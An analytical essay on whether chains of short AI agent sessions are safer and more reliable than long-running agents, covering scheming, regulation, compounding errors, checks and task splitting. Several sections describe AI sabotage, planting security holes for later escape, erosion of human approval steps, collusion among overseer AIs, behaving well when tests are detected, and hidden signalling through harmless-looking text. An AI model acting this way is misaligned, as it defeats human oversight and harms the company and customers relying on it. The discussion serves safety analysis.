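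Cognition isn't losing customers even though people still review the code changes Devin proposes, which suggests that the pauses aren't a crippling disadvantage. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Cognition's annualised revenue rose from $37 million in May 2025 to $492 million a year later, and that Devin still needs a person's approval to reverse a change to a live system. The growth shows that these checks haven't driven customers away, but not that customers value them. A Latent Space interview with Yan and Cole Murray covers why accepting AI-written code with no human review breaks down after about two weeks. Alberti expects that in a year or two 90% of agent sessions will start unprompted, find a problem and message someone with the fix. People would still receive the results, even though they would no longer set most of the tasks.

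## The case that a chain can pursue long-range goals as a whole

A series of two-hour sessions could work towards an outcome months away, either because every session runs a model that already pursues distant outcomes or because the program linking the sessions supplies the goal. This third position conflicts with the views of both supporters of short sessions and supporters of long-running agents, who mostly agree that a chain has no lasting aim of its own. The first group counts this as a safety benefit and the second as a weakness. If the third position is right, splitting a project could make each piece look modest without making the whole any safer.

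### Session, objective and training episode

A designer who wants a "short-horizon" system can limit the session, the objective or the training episode. A session limit, set in the harness, caps how long one run lasts and how much it can remember. The objective is what the instructions ask for. A session told to convert a subscription table is finished once the table is converted, but a company can also ask a two-hour session for the next step in a five-year plan to dominate its market. Training episodes come earlier and shape what the model cares about in every session, because every session runs the same weights.

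| Session | Objective | Training episodes | Where a long-range aim could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Short | Only from training that produced one by accident |
| Short | Short | Long | The model, in every session |
| Short | Long | Short | The orchestrator or the plan in shared state |
| Long | Short | Short | Little in the design, though behaviour may drift |
| Long | Long | Long | The model and the instructions |

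An agent that answers unrelated support tickets for a month without a restart has a long session but short objectives, and may be less worrying than a chain of two-hour sessions that all serve one plan.

A company that builds a chain usually controls only the session and the objective. The model's developer chose the training episodes, and it may not know how far ahead they trained the model to look.

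### Short sessions of a model trained on long tasks

Carlsmith imagines a developer that trains a model on month-long episodes. Training then corrects the model for ignoring consequences up to a month after each action, but doesn't push it to care about anything later. A goal about outcomes years away earns no extra reward, and it lowers reward whenever the model gives up some of this month's score for it, unless the model is behaving well in training as part of a plan for later. This argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is equally strong for five-minute and year-long episodes.

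He still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A schemer needs habits of thought that serve a distant goal, such as reasoning about long-term consequences and predicting them well, and a model trained on month-long projects would already have more of these. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a month or a year would more easily come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He calls this intuition very hazy and doesn't know how to justify it, and neither argument is based on experiments.

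Even without a beyond-episode goal, a model with long episodes can behave more like a schemer. Suppose an AI would need at least six months to seize control of its own reward. Carlsmith points out that a model seeking only reward within a shorter episode would have no reason to support a plan to do so, and would report other AIs that were planning it if reporting earned it reward. This is less reassuring as episodes get longer. If a company runs a model trained on month-long episodes for two hours at a time, it can't be sure whether the model will seek reward over the two hours or the month.

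How much the two-hour limit helps also depends on what the model's preferences are about. If each session's preferences concern only the reward for its own work, session 3 gains nothing by helping session 40, and Carlsmith's picture of a succession of distinct agents holds. But suppose training left the model with a preference about the world, such as that AI systems should get more access to the company's accounts. All sixty sessions of the billing project would share that preference, so session 3 could act for the benefit of session 40 without an agreement, because both would prefer the same outcome.

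A harmful act can be short even when its benefit comes months later. Carlsmith uses "early undermining" to mean sabotage by an AI that is still too weak to escape human control, such as planting a security hole in a developer's code for a later escape. He compares software written to impress a supervisor who can't program with software written to embezzle from the company without the supervisor noticing. Either can be written in two hours, and the supervisor could miss the bugs in the first and the theft in the second. Carlsmith expects a model that cares only about reward within the episode to write mostly the impressive software, while a schemer might write either.

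### Training that reaches further than its episodes

Developers who want long-range results can't always use long episodes. To train a model to maximise a company's profit over a year, they would have to let it act, wait a year, reward it and repeat this many times. Carlsmith describes using short episodes instead and rewarding behaviour that looks likely to raise next year's profit. The model might learn only to please whoever judges its behaviour, but if it learns to care about the profit itself, the developers have deliberately given it a beyond-episode goal.

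He thinks such a model could still become a schemer, because how far ahead it looks now depends on how far ahead the assessor looks rather than on the length of the episode. The assessments are also noisy. A person may judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years without seeing that it will harm other people, whereas a reward given after three years could reflect the harm. The developers would therefore find it harder to tell which long-term goal they had instilled. But if the assessor judges well and is hard to manipulate, a model that simply pursues the profit will score about as well as one that tries to please the assessor, so pretending gains a model little.

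This is awkward for supporters of chains, because MONA, the Google DeepMind training method, also rewards each step on an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. Carlsmith's report predates MONA, but his worry applies to it too. A MONA model could learn to seek the overseer's approval for each step, or it could learn to care about the distant result the overseer has in mind. The MONA experiments measured whether models hacked their rewards, and the good results are consistent with either possibility.

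Training can also accidentally span sessions. For example, a developer might discover in session 40 that the tests from session 3 were useless and retroactively lower session 3's reward. Carlsmith warns that editing old rewards could "extend the episode". The model might learn to care about its recorded score never being changed, which is a goal with no time limit.

Selecting among models has a similar effect. In Carlsmith's toy example, a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favours an agent that sacrifices earlier games to prepare for the last one. In the same way, a developer that trained on each billing session separately, but kept whichever version of the model finished the most projects, would be selecting for how all sixty sessions perform as a whole. Carlsmith notes that this kind of selection may exert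 much weaker pressure than training directly on rewards.

### An aim in the program around the sessions

A chain can have a long-range aim even if the model has none. It takes a short loop:

1. A program reads a file that contains the goal and a record of the work so far.
2. It starts a fresh session and asks for the step that would best serve the goal.
3. The session carries out the step and updates the file.
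4. The program returns to the beginning unless the goal has been reached.

Each session answers one question and ends, but the chain keeps working towards the same outcome. When one route is blocked, the next session reads about the failure and tries another. Suppose the billing file gives a deadline of 1 June and notes that waiting for the finance manager's approval is causing delays. Session 20 might bundle several changes into one request, and session 27 might classify a change as routine so that it needs no approval. Each is a sensible answer to the question that session was given. By session 50 the manager could be approving very little, although no session planned that. An orchestrator could reach the same result faster, because it knows the whole plan while each subagent sees only a piece that looks harmless.

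Carlsmith grants that a short-term planner is easily turned into a dangerous long-term one, citing Yudkowsky's remark that such a planner needs only one more "outer shell command" to become frightening. That command is a program, like the loop above, that carries out the planner's proposals instead of showing them to a person. Carlsmith also cites the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, about a careful builder who relies on deliberate gaps in a text-predicting model's abilities to keep it from doing unlimited harm.

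His reply is that the wrong shell command can make many things dangerous, including an AI with good goals, and that a system someone could misuse doesn't raise all the same concerns as one that is already dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of the planner, but a much weaker defence of a chain that a program runs, because the chain already includes the shell command. In his billion-dollar example, the safety came from the person who judged each step. If a program judges the steps instead, the argument no longer applies, even though the sessions are just as short.

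Programmers increasingly build such loops. Ronacher (2026) describes systems in which a machine takes work from a queue, attempts it and stops. The harness then decides whether the work is finished. If not, it may send another message, start a fresh session with modified context or move the task to another machine, so work continues past the point at which the model would have declared itself done. He quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that he no longer prompts Claude and that his job is now to write loops.

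Carlsmith thinks the best way to get AI to pursue year-long goals may be a "language model agent", assembled from trained models that nobody optimised very directly to achieve the user's goal. He wouldn't call this agent a schemer, because his term covers goals that arise in training, but it could still hide its intentions if exposure threatened its goal. If a developer trained the whole agent end to end, his analysis of scheming would broadly apply to it.

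### Would a chain count as a long-term planning agent?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They worry most about agents trained by reinforcement learning that plan over long periods far better than people do, because such an agent has a strong incentive to remove people who might withhold its reward.

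They also doubt that tests would reveal the danger. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that giving a capable agent a real opportunity to escape is too risky, and that an agent that recognises a fake opportunity will behave well so that people deploy it.

The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plans it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The definition has no minimum running time. A model trained on long-horizon tasks probably fits it already, since Cohen calls long-horizon reinforcement learning agents the central example in current research. Running that model for two hours at a time would not exempt it from the restriction, which applies to building it.

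A chain of short-horizon sessions also seems to fit if "algorithm" includes the program that chooses the steps, but regulators would probably miss it. In the interview, Cohen suggested identifying dangerous agents by a list of capabilities and by the computing resources and training needed to make them. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. But writing a loop around an existing model takes almost no computation. To cover the chain, a regulator would have to restrict the model inside it or look at how the finished system operates. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Under such a rule, sixty sessions linked by a program would presumably count as one long sequence, unless a person properly reviewed every handoff.

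The definition also covers some systems that supporters of chains consider safe. Carlsmith's planner seeks only the reward for today's proposal, but it arguably counts because someone designed it to produce plans for a year-long goal. Carlsmith's reassurance depends on why the planner produces its plans, which a regulator can see much less easily than the plans themselves. Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems, because nobody yet knows exactly where the boundary between harmless and dangerous systems lies.

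He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however capable they are, because he doesn't expect them to use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. In 2024 he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" of human imitation and rather weak reinforcement learning. Developers have relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning since then, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover the models in today's chains.

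Cohen has also designed an agent that resembles the safest possible link in a chain. His "Boxed Myopic AI" talks with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. When the person presses the button to leave, the session and the training episode both end before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects can't change its reward.

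Most chains are less isolated than Cohen's design. A coding session edits shared files as it runs, and other sessions may read them before anyone scores its work. The billing project could come closer to that design if each session worked on a private copy and someone scored the result before merging it, provided the developer had trained the model under the same rule. Cohen admits that a sealed agent would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency.

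### Why a chain may still be easier to control

Supporters of chains can accept much of this and still prefer them to one long-running agent. If the long-range aim is in a plan file, a person can read it and change it. Carlsmith notes that some worries about AI learning the wrong goal apply differently to language model agents, because information about the goal is so accessible. But a preference in the model's weights doesn't appear in any file, and in the DeepMind loan experiment a model conveyed forbidden information through the tone of an ordinary-looking document. The value of readable files therefore depends on how often sessions can influence one another through text that looks harmless, and on how well the goals in those files survive repeated handoffs. Later sections cover the evidence on both.

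A company can also halt a chain by not starting the next session, without interrupting work in progress as it would with a long-running agent. A session that aims only at its own result has no reason to resist this. But if a program starts the next session within a second, nobody has time to decide whether to halt the chain, so this advantage depends on how much review people can manage.

Narrow permissions are the safeguard that depends least on the model's motives. Session 12 can be allowed to read the old subscription table and write to a test copy, and only the final session needs credentials for live customer records. A harness can also change a long-running agent's permissions, but a new session is a natural time to do it. The protection is incomplete because the final session may run code that session 12 wrote. An orchestrator that hands out the permissions also controls all of them,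 whatever limits each session has.

Sabotage that takes several sessions is harder without a shared memory. If session 3 weakens a test, session 40 has to find it among thousands of files and work out how to exploit it, without relying on a note that a reviewer would also understand. Two sessions running the same weights may have the same preferences, but session 40 still wouldn't know where to look. The company can make this harder still by mixing models from different developers.

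Cohen is less reassured about cooperation among AIs. In the Center for AI Policy interview, he argued that when weaker AIs oversee stronger ones, they could collude without elaborate coordination. One powerful agent could take charge and set every overseer's reward to the maximum, and the others would only have to do nothing. In a chain, a reviewing session would only have to let a bad handoff through. Cohen was describing agents capable of escaping human control, but researchers can test whether weaker agents leave each other usable signals. Some sabotage doesn't require collusion. If session 3 writes code that copies customer records to an outside server on a certain date, the code will run on that date even if no later session knows about it.

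## How errors add up over a chain, and what a check at each handoff buys

In a project of sixty sessions, any session can go wrong, and a mistake in session 3 can spoil whatever later sessions build on it. Saving work between sessions limits the damage from crashes and interruptions, but it doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices.

### Two watchmakers

In 1962 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used a story about two watchmakers to show how much work an interruption can destroy. Tempus and Hora both make watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus has to assemble each watch in one go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one and makes the watch from ten of those. Each watch takes 111 small assemblies, and when Hora is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on.

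Caulfield (2016), in *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware*, quotes Simon's calculation that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch if there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added. That figure is about twice the correct value, because Simon used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per assembly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives a corrected derivation. With a chance p of interruption at each part, a unit of k parts takes an average of ((1 − p)^−k − 1)/p steps, including repeated ones. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps and Hora 1,174, so Hora is about 1,973 times as fast.

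The formula also fits an agent that crashes. Suppose the billing agent has a 1% chance of crashing in each hour of work and loses all its work when it does. The 120-hour project would then take 234 hours of work on average. If the agent saved its results every two hours, the project would take 122 hours. A long-running agent can also save its work, as the Salesforce agent does in its state file, so the story supports frequent saving more than short sessions.

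It also depends on the pieces being the right ones. Caulfield remarks that Hora with the wrong subassemblies would do little better than Tempus.

A ringing telephone is obvious, but agents' mistakes are often much harder to notice. If session 12 mishandles blank end dates when it converts a table, the table still loads, and session 31 builds on it. Hora's method protects against interruptions, but a bent gear inside a finished unit goes into the watch unless Hora inspects the unit first.

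### Sixty sessions and a check

Suppose each two-hour session of the billing project has a 95% chance of producing sound work, and one bad session ruins the project. The chance that all sixty sessions go well is then 0.95^60, or about 5%.

Suppose a check at each handoff catches 90% of failures and never rejects sound work, and the harness reruns a rejected session until the check accepts the result. Out of 1,000 attempts, the check accepts all 950 sound ones and five of the 50 failures. So 950 of every 955 accepted results are sound, and the chance that all 60 sessions in the project are sound is (950/955)^60, or about 73%. If the check catches 99% of failures, that chance rises to about 97%. With reruns, the harness runs about 63 sessions instead of 60.

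| Chance that one session succeeds | No check | Check catches 90% | Check catches 99% | Sessions run with the 99% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 73% | 97% | 63 |
| 80% | almost 0 | 23% | 86% | 75 |
| 46% | almost 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 129 |

The bottom row uses the success rate OpenAI reported for its agents on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks. Even at that rate, a very good check gives the project a 50% chance of success for about twice the work. When sessions are already fairly reliable, halving their failure rate helps about as much as halving the share of failures the check misses, so a company can work on whichever is cheaper.

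These figures assume that failures are independent, so a rerun is no more likely to fail because the first attempt did. They also assume that one bad session makes the whole project fail, which is too pessimistic for much real work, because later sessions repair some faults and customers never notice others.

### When failures repeat

An agent that fails at a task often fails at it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

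Suppose, as an extreme case, that 5% of the billing pieces are ones the model always gets wrong. Each rerun produces another wrong result, which has a 10% chance of slipping past the check. A harness that reruns until the check accepts something will eventually accept a bad piece. The project's chance of success falls back to 5%, as if there were no check.

The project is more likely to succeed if the harness doesn't rerun rejected pieces. If the harness sends a piece to a person the first time it is rejected, and the person always fixes it, the project succeeds about 74% of the time and the person handles about three pieces. If the harness allows three attempts before calling the person, the project succeeds 44% of the time.

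### When the checker shares the mistake

A program can check some handoffs, such as by comparing the totals in two tables. For others, the company would probably use another language model, and models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this tendency is substantially stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A checker from the same family as the worker may therefore miss the very mistakes the worker tends to make.

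Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a set of ten, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the standard formula for equally correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), even a thousand such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In the billing project, two independent checks that each catch 90% of failures would together catch 99%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.21, the pair would catch about 97%, and the project would succeed 91% of the time instead of 97%. With only one check, it would succeed 73% of the time.

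Using a different kind of judge may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, and both made mistakes in the same places.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16% of their errors when judging research tasks and 21% when judging coding tasks. Even that overlap could be more than chance would produce, depending on how often each model errs. Two verifiers that each erred independently a tenth of the time would share only about 5% of their combined errors. Using verifiers from different developers looks worthwhile, but their judgments can't be assumed to be independent.

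A manual review of the verifiers' mistakes in the same study found that some verifiers accepted part of a task as the whole, and some invented requirements that weren't in the instructions. Invented requirements cause false alarms, which waste time and also let more failures through, because each rerun can produce a new failure that the check misses. If the 90% check also rejected half of all sound work, the project's chance of success would fall from 73% to 53%, and the harness would run about 125 sessions.

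Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a chain, the company needs to measure the share of the worker's own failures that the check misses. At a 5% failure rate, it would have to grade about 2,000 sessions to see 100 failures, and it would need roughly that many failures to confidently tell a check that catches 90% of them from one that catches 99%. A person could check every handoff instead, but that would take time and attention, which a later section covers.

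### Half-lives

All this takes a session's success rate as given. Without checks, whether sixty short sessions are more likely to succeed than one long run depends on how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed the simplest possibility, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has got. The minutes are those a person would need. The chance of finishing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life and equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

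Under this model, the way the work is divided doesn't change the chance of finishing it. In Ord's example, an hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. An agent with a 40-hour half-life finishes the 120-hour billing project one time in eight. If the project is split into sixty two-hour sessions, each session succeeds 96.6% of the time, and all sixty succeed one time in eight.

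A failure caught at a handoff loses two hours of work, compared with 120 if it is caught at the end. If the company lets one agent do the whole project, applies a 90% check to the finished system and starts again whenever the check rejects it, it ends up with a sound system 59% of the time, after about 565 hours of work on average. With the same check at every handoff, it succeeds 81% of the time after about 124 hours. This comparison favors the long run by assuming that a check can find a fault in a whole billing system as easily as in one table. But in Ord's model, clearing the context adds nothing, so a long-running agent that stopped for the same check every two hours, and could go back to its last accepted version, would do as well as the chain.

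### Whether a fresh start lowers the risk

The data don't quite fit Ord's model, which assumes a constant risk of failure. It implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that AI models' 80% horizons are between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, in which the chance of surviving t hours is 2^(−(t/h)^k). The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

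The value of k matters a lot for chains. The table below is based on a 40-hour horizon, perfect handoffs, no checks, and a risk that resets with each session.

| Risk of failure during a task | One 120-hour run succeeds | All sixty two-hour sessions succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 26% | 0.1% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 0.2% | 90% |

If the risk of error really falls as a session goes on, each new session returns the project to the riskiest stretch of work. That would be a strong argument for long-running agents.

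Zhao shows that the curves can't settle this. Tasks differ in difficulty, and agents tend to fail early on the hard ones, so the tasks they are still working on at hour ten are disproportionately easy. The risk then seems to fall across the whole set of tasks even if it is constant or rising within each one. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that a curve of the kind METR fits, if it is shallow enough, is compatible with a risk that falls, stays level or rises.

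Repeated runs of the same task give more information than single runs. If two runs nearly always end the same way, the gentle slope of the overall curve comes mostly from differences between tasks, and the chance of success on any one task must fall quite sharply as length grows. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t, so we can calculate k from the distance between the two curves.

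Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. No model in either of the two data releases showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older release, the five most capable models all showed a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches. Zhao could make that comparison for five of the ten most capable models in the newer release, and three of those five showed a rising risk. But none of the ten showed a rising risk when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured, not estimated, how long people take.

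The method also can't distinguish between an agent getting worse as it works and tasks getting harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao says data on the same task cut off at several lengths would settle the question, but METR's data include none. If long tasks are simply harder, a fresh session helps only when the pieces are easier than the whole. Most of the evidence for a falling risk has not held up, and the evidence for a rising one is suggestive but fragile. A company would be unwise to count on a fresh session alone to reduce errors.

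### A million steps without an error

With good enough checks, a chain can be extremely long. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as finely as possible. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models could manage five or six disks, but their success rate fell sharply beyond that.

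The team, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, gave each move to a separate agent. The agent's prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returned the next move and the new position, which a program put in the next agent's prompt. Each session was a single call to the model, and the handoff was one short line of text.

The program chose each move by vote, asking the model repeatedly until one answer led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of two votes gives about one error in 9,800 moves, and a lead of three gives about one in 970,000. Each extra vote of lead cuts the errors by a factor of 99, so a project 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote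 larger for about the same expected number of errors. The necessary k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total number of model calls grows in proportion to s × ln s.

Voting works only if the pieces are tiny. Votes count together only when the answers match exactly, and a longer run of moves is less likely to be free of errors. With a 1% error rate and a target of a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, giving each agent 100 moves instead of one would roughly double the expected cost, and giving each agent 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 17,000.

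The program also discarded suspicious answers before counting votes. In trial runs, when a model's reasoning went wrong, it tended to produce very long answers or break the required format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The researchers first used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but found it better to discard them. Discarding made little difference to the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting works poorly on such moves because a repeated error looks like agreement.

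The full test used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. An answer needed a three-vote lead to win, so the run took more than three million calls. It made no errors. Voting settled most moves in the first three rounds, but one move took 18. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and the researchers warn that a single such step could make a long project fail. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the samples don't all make the same mistake.

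### What the puzzle left out

Every prompt contained the strategy, because Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could think of one. They acknowledge that anyone could write a short program to solve the puzzle.

Every move also had one right answer, so a program could count votes by comparing text. But two agents converting the billing system's subscription table would write different code, and both versions might work. The researchers propose using a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model makes mistakes too.

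Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, stopping at a three-vote lead gives the right answer 23% of the time, and stopping at a ten-vote lead gives it less than 2% of the time. Suppose most sessions would treat a blank end date as an error, when in the old billing system it means the subscription is still active. More votes would make the company more certain of the wrong rule.

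The puzzle's state was also tiny. The positions of 20 disks contain everything that matters about the previous half million moves, so nothing gets lost at a handoff. In the billing project, nobody can say in advance which of session 3's discoveries session 40 will need. The puzzle therefore leaves out much of the difficulty of a real chain, which is deciding what to hand over.

The researchers have begun testing less structured problems. In early trials, some agents split a task in two, others voted on the best split, and others solved the smallest pieces. The researchers call the results on multiplying large numbers promising. Experiments on less regular work, such as writing software, are a better guide to the billing project than the puzzle is.

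Meyerson and colleagues also claim a safety benefit, because an agent that sees only one small step is easier to confine and audit and has less opportunity to collude. That seems right about each agent, but the system as a whole still pursued a goal a million steps away.

### Where to put the checks

A check between neighbouring sessions looks at one piece of work at a time, so it can miss faults in how the pieces fit together. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of checks that cover several pieces at once. It treats a task as a set of yes-or-no claims, such as "this step of the proof is valid". Some agents judge single claims, while verifiers test whether a small group of claims is consistent. The mathematics comes from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver rebuild a message after losing some of its bits.

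In Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's model, an agent may decline to judge its claim, a verifier may fail to return a verdict, and a message between them may get lost. Over several rounds, the agents combine whatever arrived and fill in the gaps. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik derive the share of claims that stays unresolved in a very large network, and a threshold separating networks that recover from those that don't. The three kinds of loss affect the threshold differently, so designers can't add them up into one noise level. A designer with a fixed budget can use the theory to calculate which loss is most worth reducing.

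A passing test is more useful than a failing one because it confirms everything it covers. If a test of three converted tables fails, it identifies the bad table only when the other two are already known to be good. Suppose the only test of how the billing system treats blank dates runs the session 12 table and the session 31 invoice program together, and it fails. Neither piece has been confirmed separately, so further rounds of the same tests won't reveal which one is wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call a cluster like this a stopping set, and they show how to break up small ones by adding verifiers that overlap with the existing ones. For a chain, this suggests putting some of the checking effort into tests that cover work from distant sessions.

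Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory assumes that any verdict that arrives is correct. They say that confidently wrong messages and correlated failures lie outside it, and give the example of code that passes a fixed set of tests and is still wrong. Like Simon's story, the theory covers losses that everyone can see. The billing company can use it to find where another test would resolve the most doubt, but not to estimate how often a bad handoff will pass every test the company has.

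## Which kinds of work survive being split

The arithmetic so far assumes that someone can cut the billing project into sixty workable pieces, but some kinds of work turn out much worse when split. The largest controlled comparison is of agents working in parallel, so only part of it applies to sessions that run one after another.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

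- In an independent team, several agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks over several rounds and checks the results before combining them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents all exchange messages and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents message one another.

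Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens per attempt. This makes the comparison fair, but messages between a team's agents left fewer tokens for the task.

The table shows how two of the teams did. The changes are relative, so a gain of 81% on financial analysis means success rose from 35% to 63%.

| Tasks | Success of one agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
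|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The decentralised team did best on the web tasks, with a gain of 9.2% over a single agent, or about three more successes in every hundred attempts. On the Minecraft tasks, all four teams did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse than single agents.

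The Minecraft tasks are short and strictly ordered. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. The first two used tokens and contributed nothing. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news and regulatory decisions while a second went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and none of them needed the others' results to begin. Kim and colleagues scored each set of tasks for complexity, and these two scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. Complexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a job can be split, and it is better to look at how much each step depends on the one before.

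Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, which suggests that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Above that level there is less to gain, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the bug-fixing and command-line tests. The 45% figure is uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimated effects. The first, the effect of adding agents, could easily be zero. The second, how that effect changes as single agents improve, is no longer statistically significant after allowing for there being only six sets of tasks. There were also exceptions to the rule. The centralised team did 19% worse than a single agent on command-line jobs, although the single agent completed only 34% of them, and the decentralised team did almost 6% better on office work,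 where the single agent completed 63%.

The same study found that, relative to a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not of how much more often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents. The ordering still supports checking work before combining it. Agents in independent teams left out a fact they needed in 24% of cases, compared with 8% in teams where an orchestrator reviewed the results.

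### From side by side to one after another

Like these teams, a chain loses information whenever one agent passes work to another. Apart from that, the Minecraft result applies less to chains than it seems to. The teams did worse because they spread an ordered job over several agents at once, whereas a chain keeps the steps in order. Its second session finds the recipe already looked up and the stone where the first session left it. Because a single chain works in sequence, it also can't be expected to produce the gain on web search, which came from looking in several places at the same time.

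The tasks were also so small that a single agent took only about seven turns, far too few to fill a context window, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit from starting with a clean one. And a company with a three-week project wouldn't hold the chain to a single agent's budget if spending more got the work done.

The 45% rule, if it holds at all, isn't a reason to avoid splitting the billing project, because an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a constant hourly risk of failure would finish the whole project one time in eight, well below 45%. The rule does suggest giving a two-hour piece to one agent instead of a team.

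Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested splitting in sequence more directly. Their harness turns a request, such as researching a topic and producing a slide deck, into as many as six ordered subtasks. Each subtask starts with the answers and files from earlier ones but without the record of how the agent got them. After the last, the harness checks the finished product against the original request and repairs any faults. The team switched the splitting and the checking on and off separately, over 104 everyday tasks with the same model:

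| Arrangement | Score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Ordered subtasks only | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

Splitting helped a little. The final check helped just as much while adding only about a fifth as much time, and the plain agent beat the full system on 12 of the 104 tasks. A language model scored the results, and a three-point difference over 104 tasks may be partly luck. Even so, splitting the work into ordered steps did not hurt results the way using teams did in Minecraft.

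### Pieces with clear edges

Any advantage of a fresh context should come from avoiding context rot, so Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, looked at peak context length, the most text any one context has to hold during a task.

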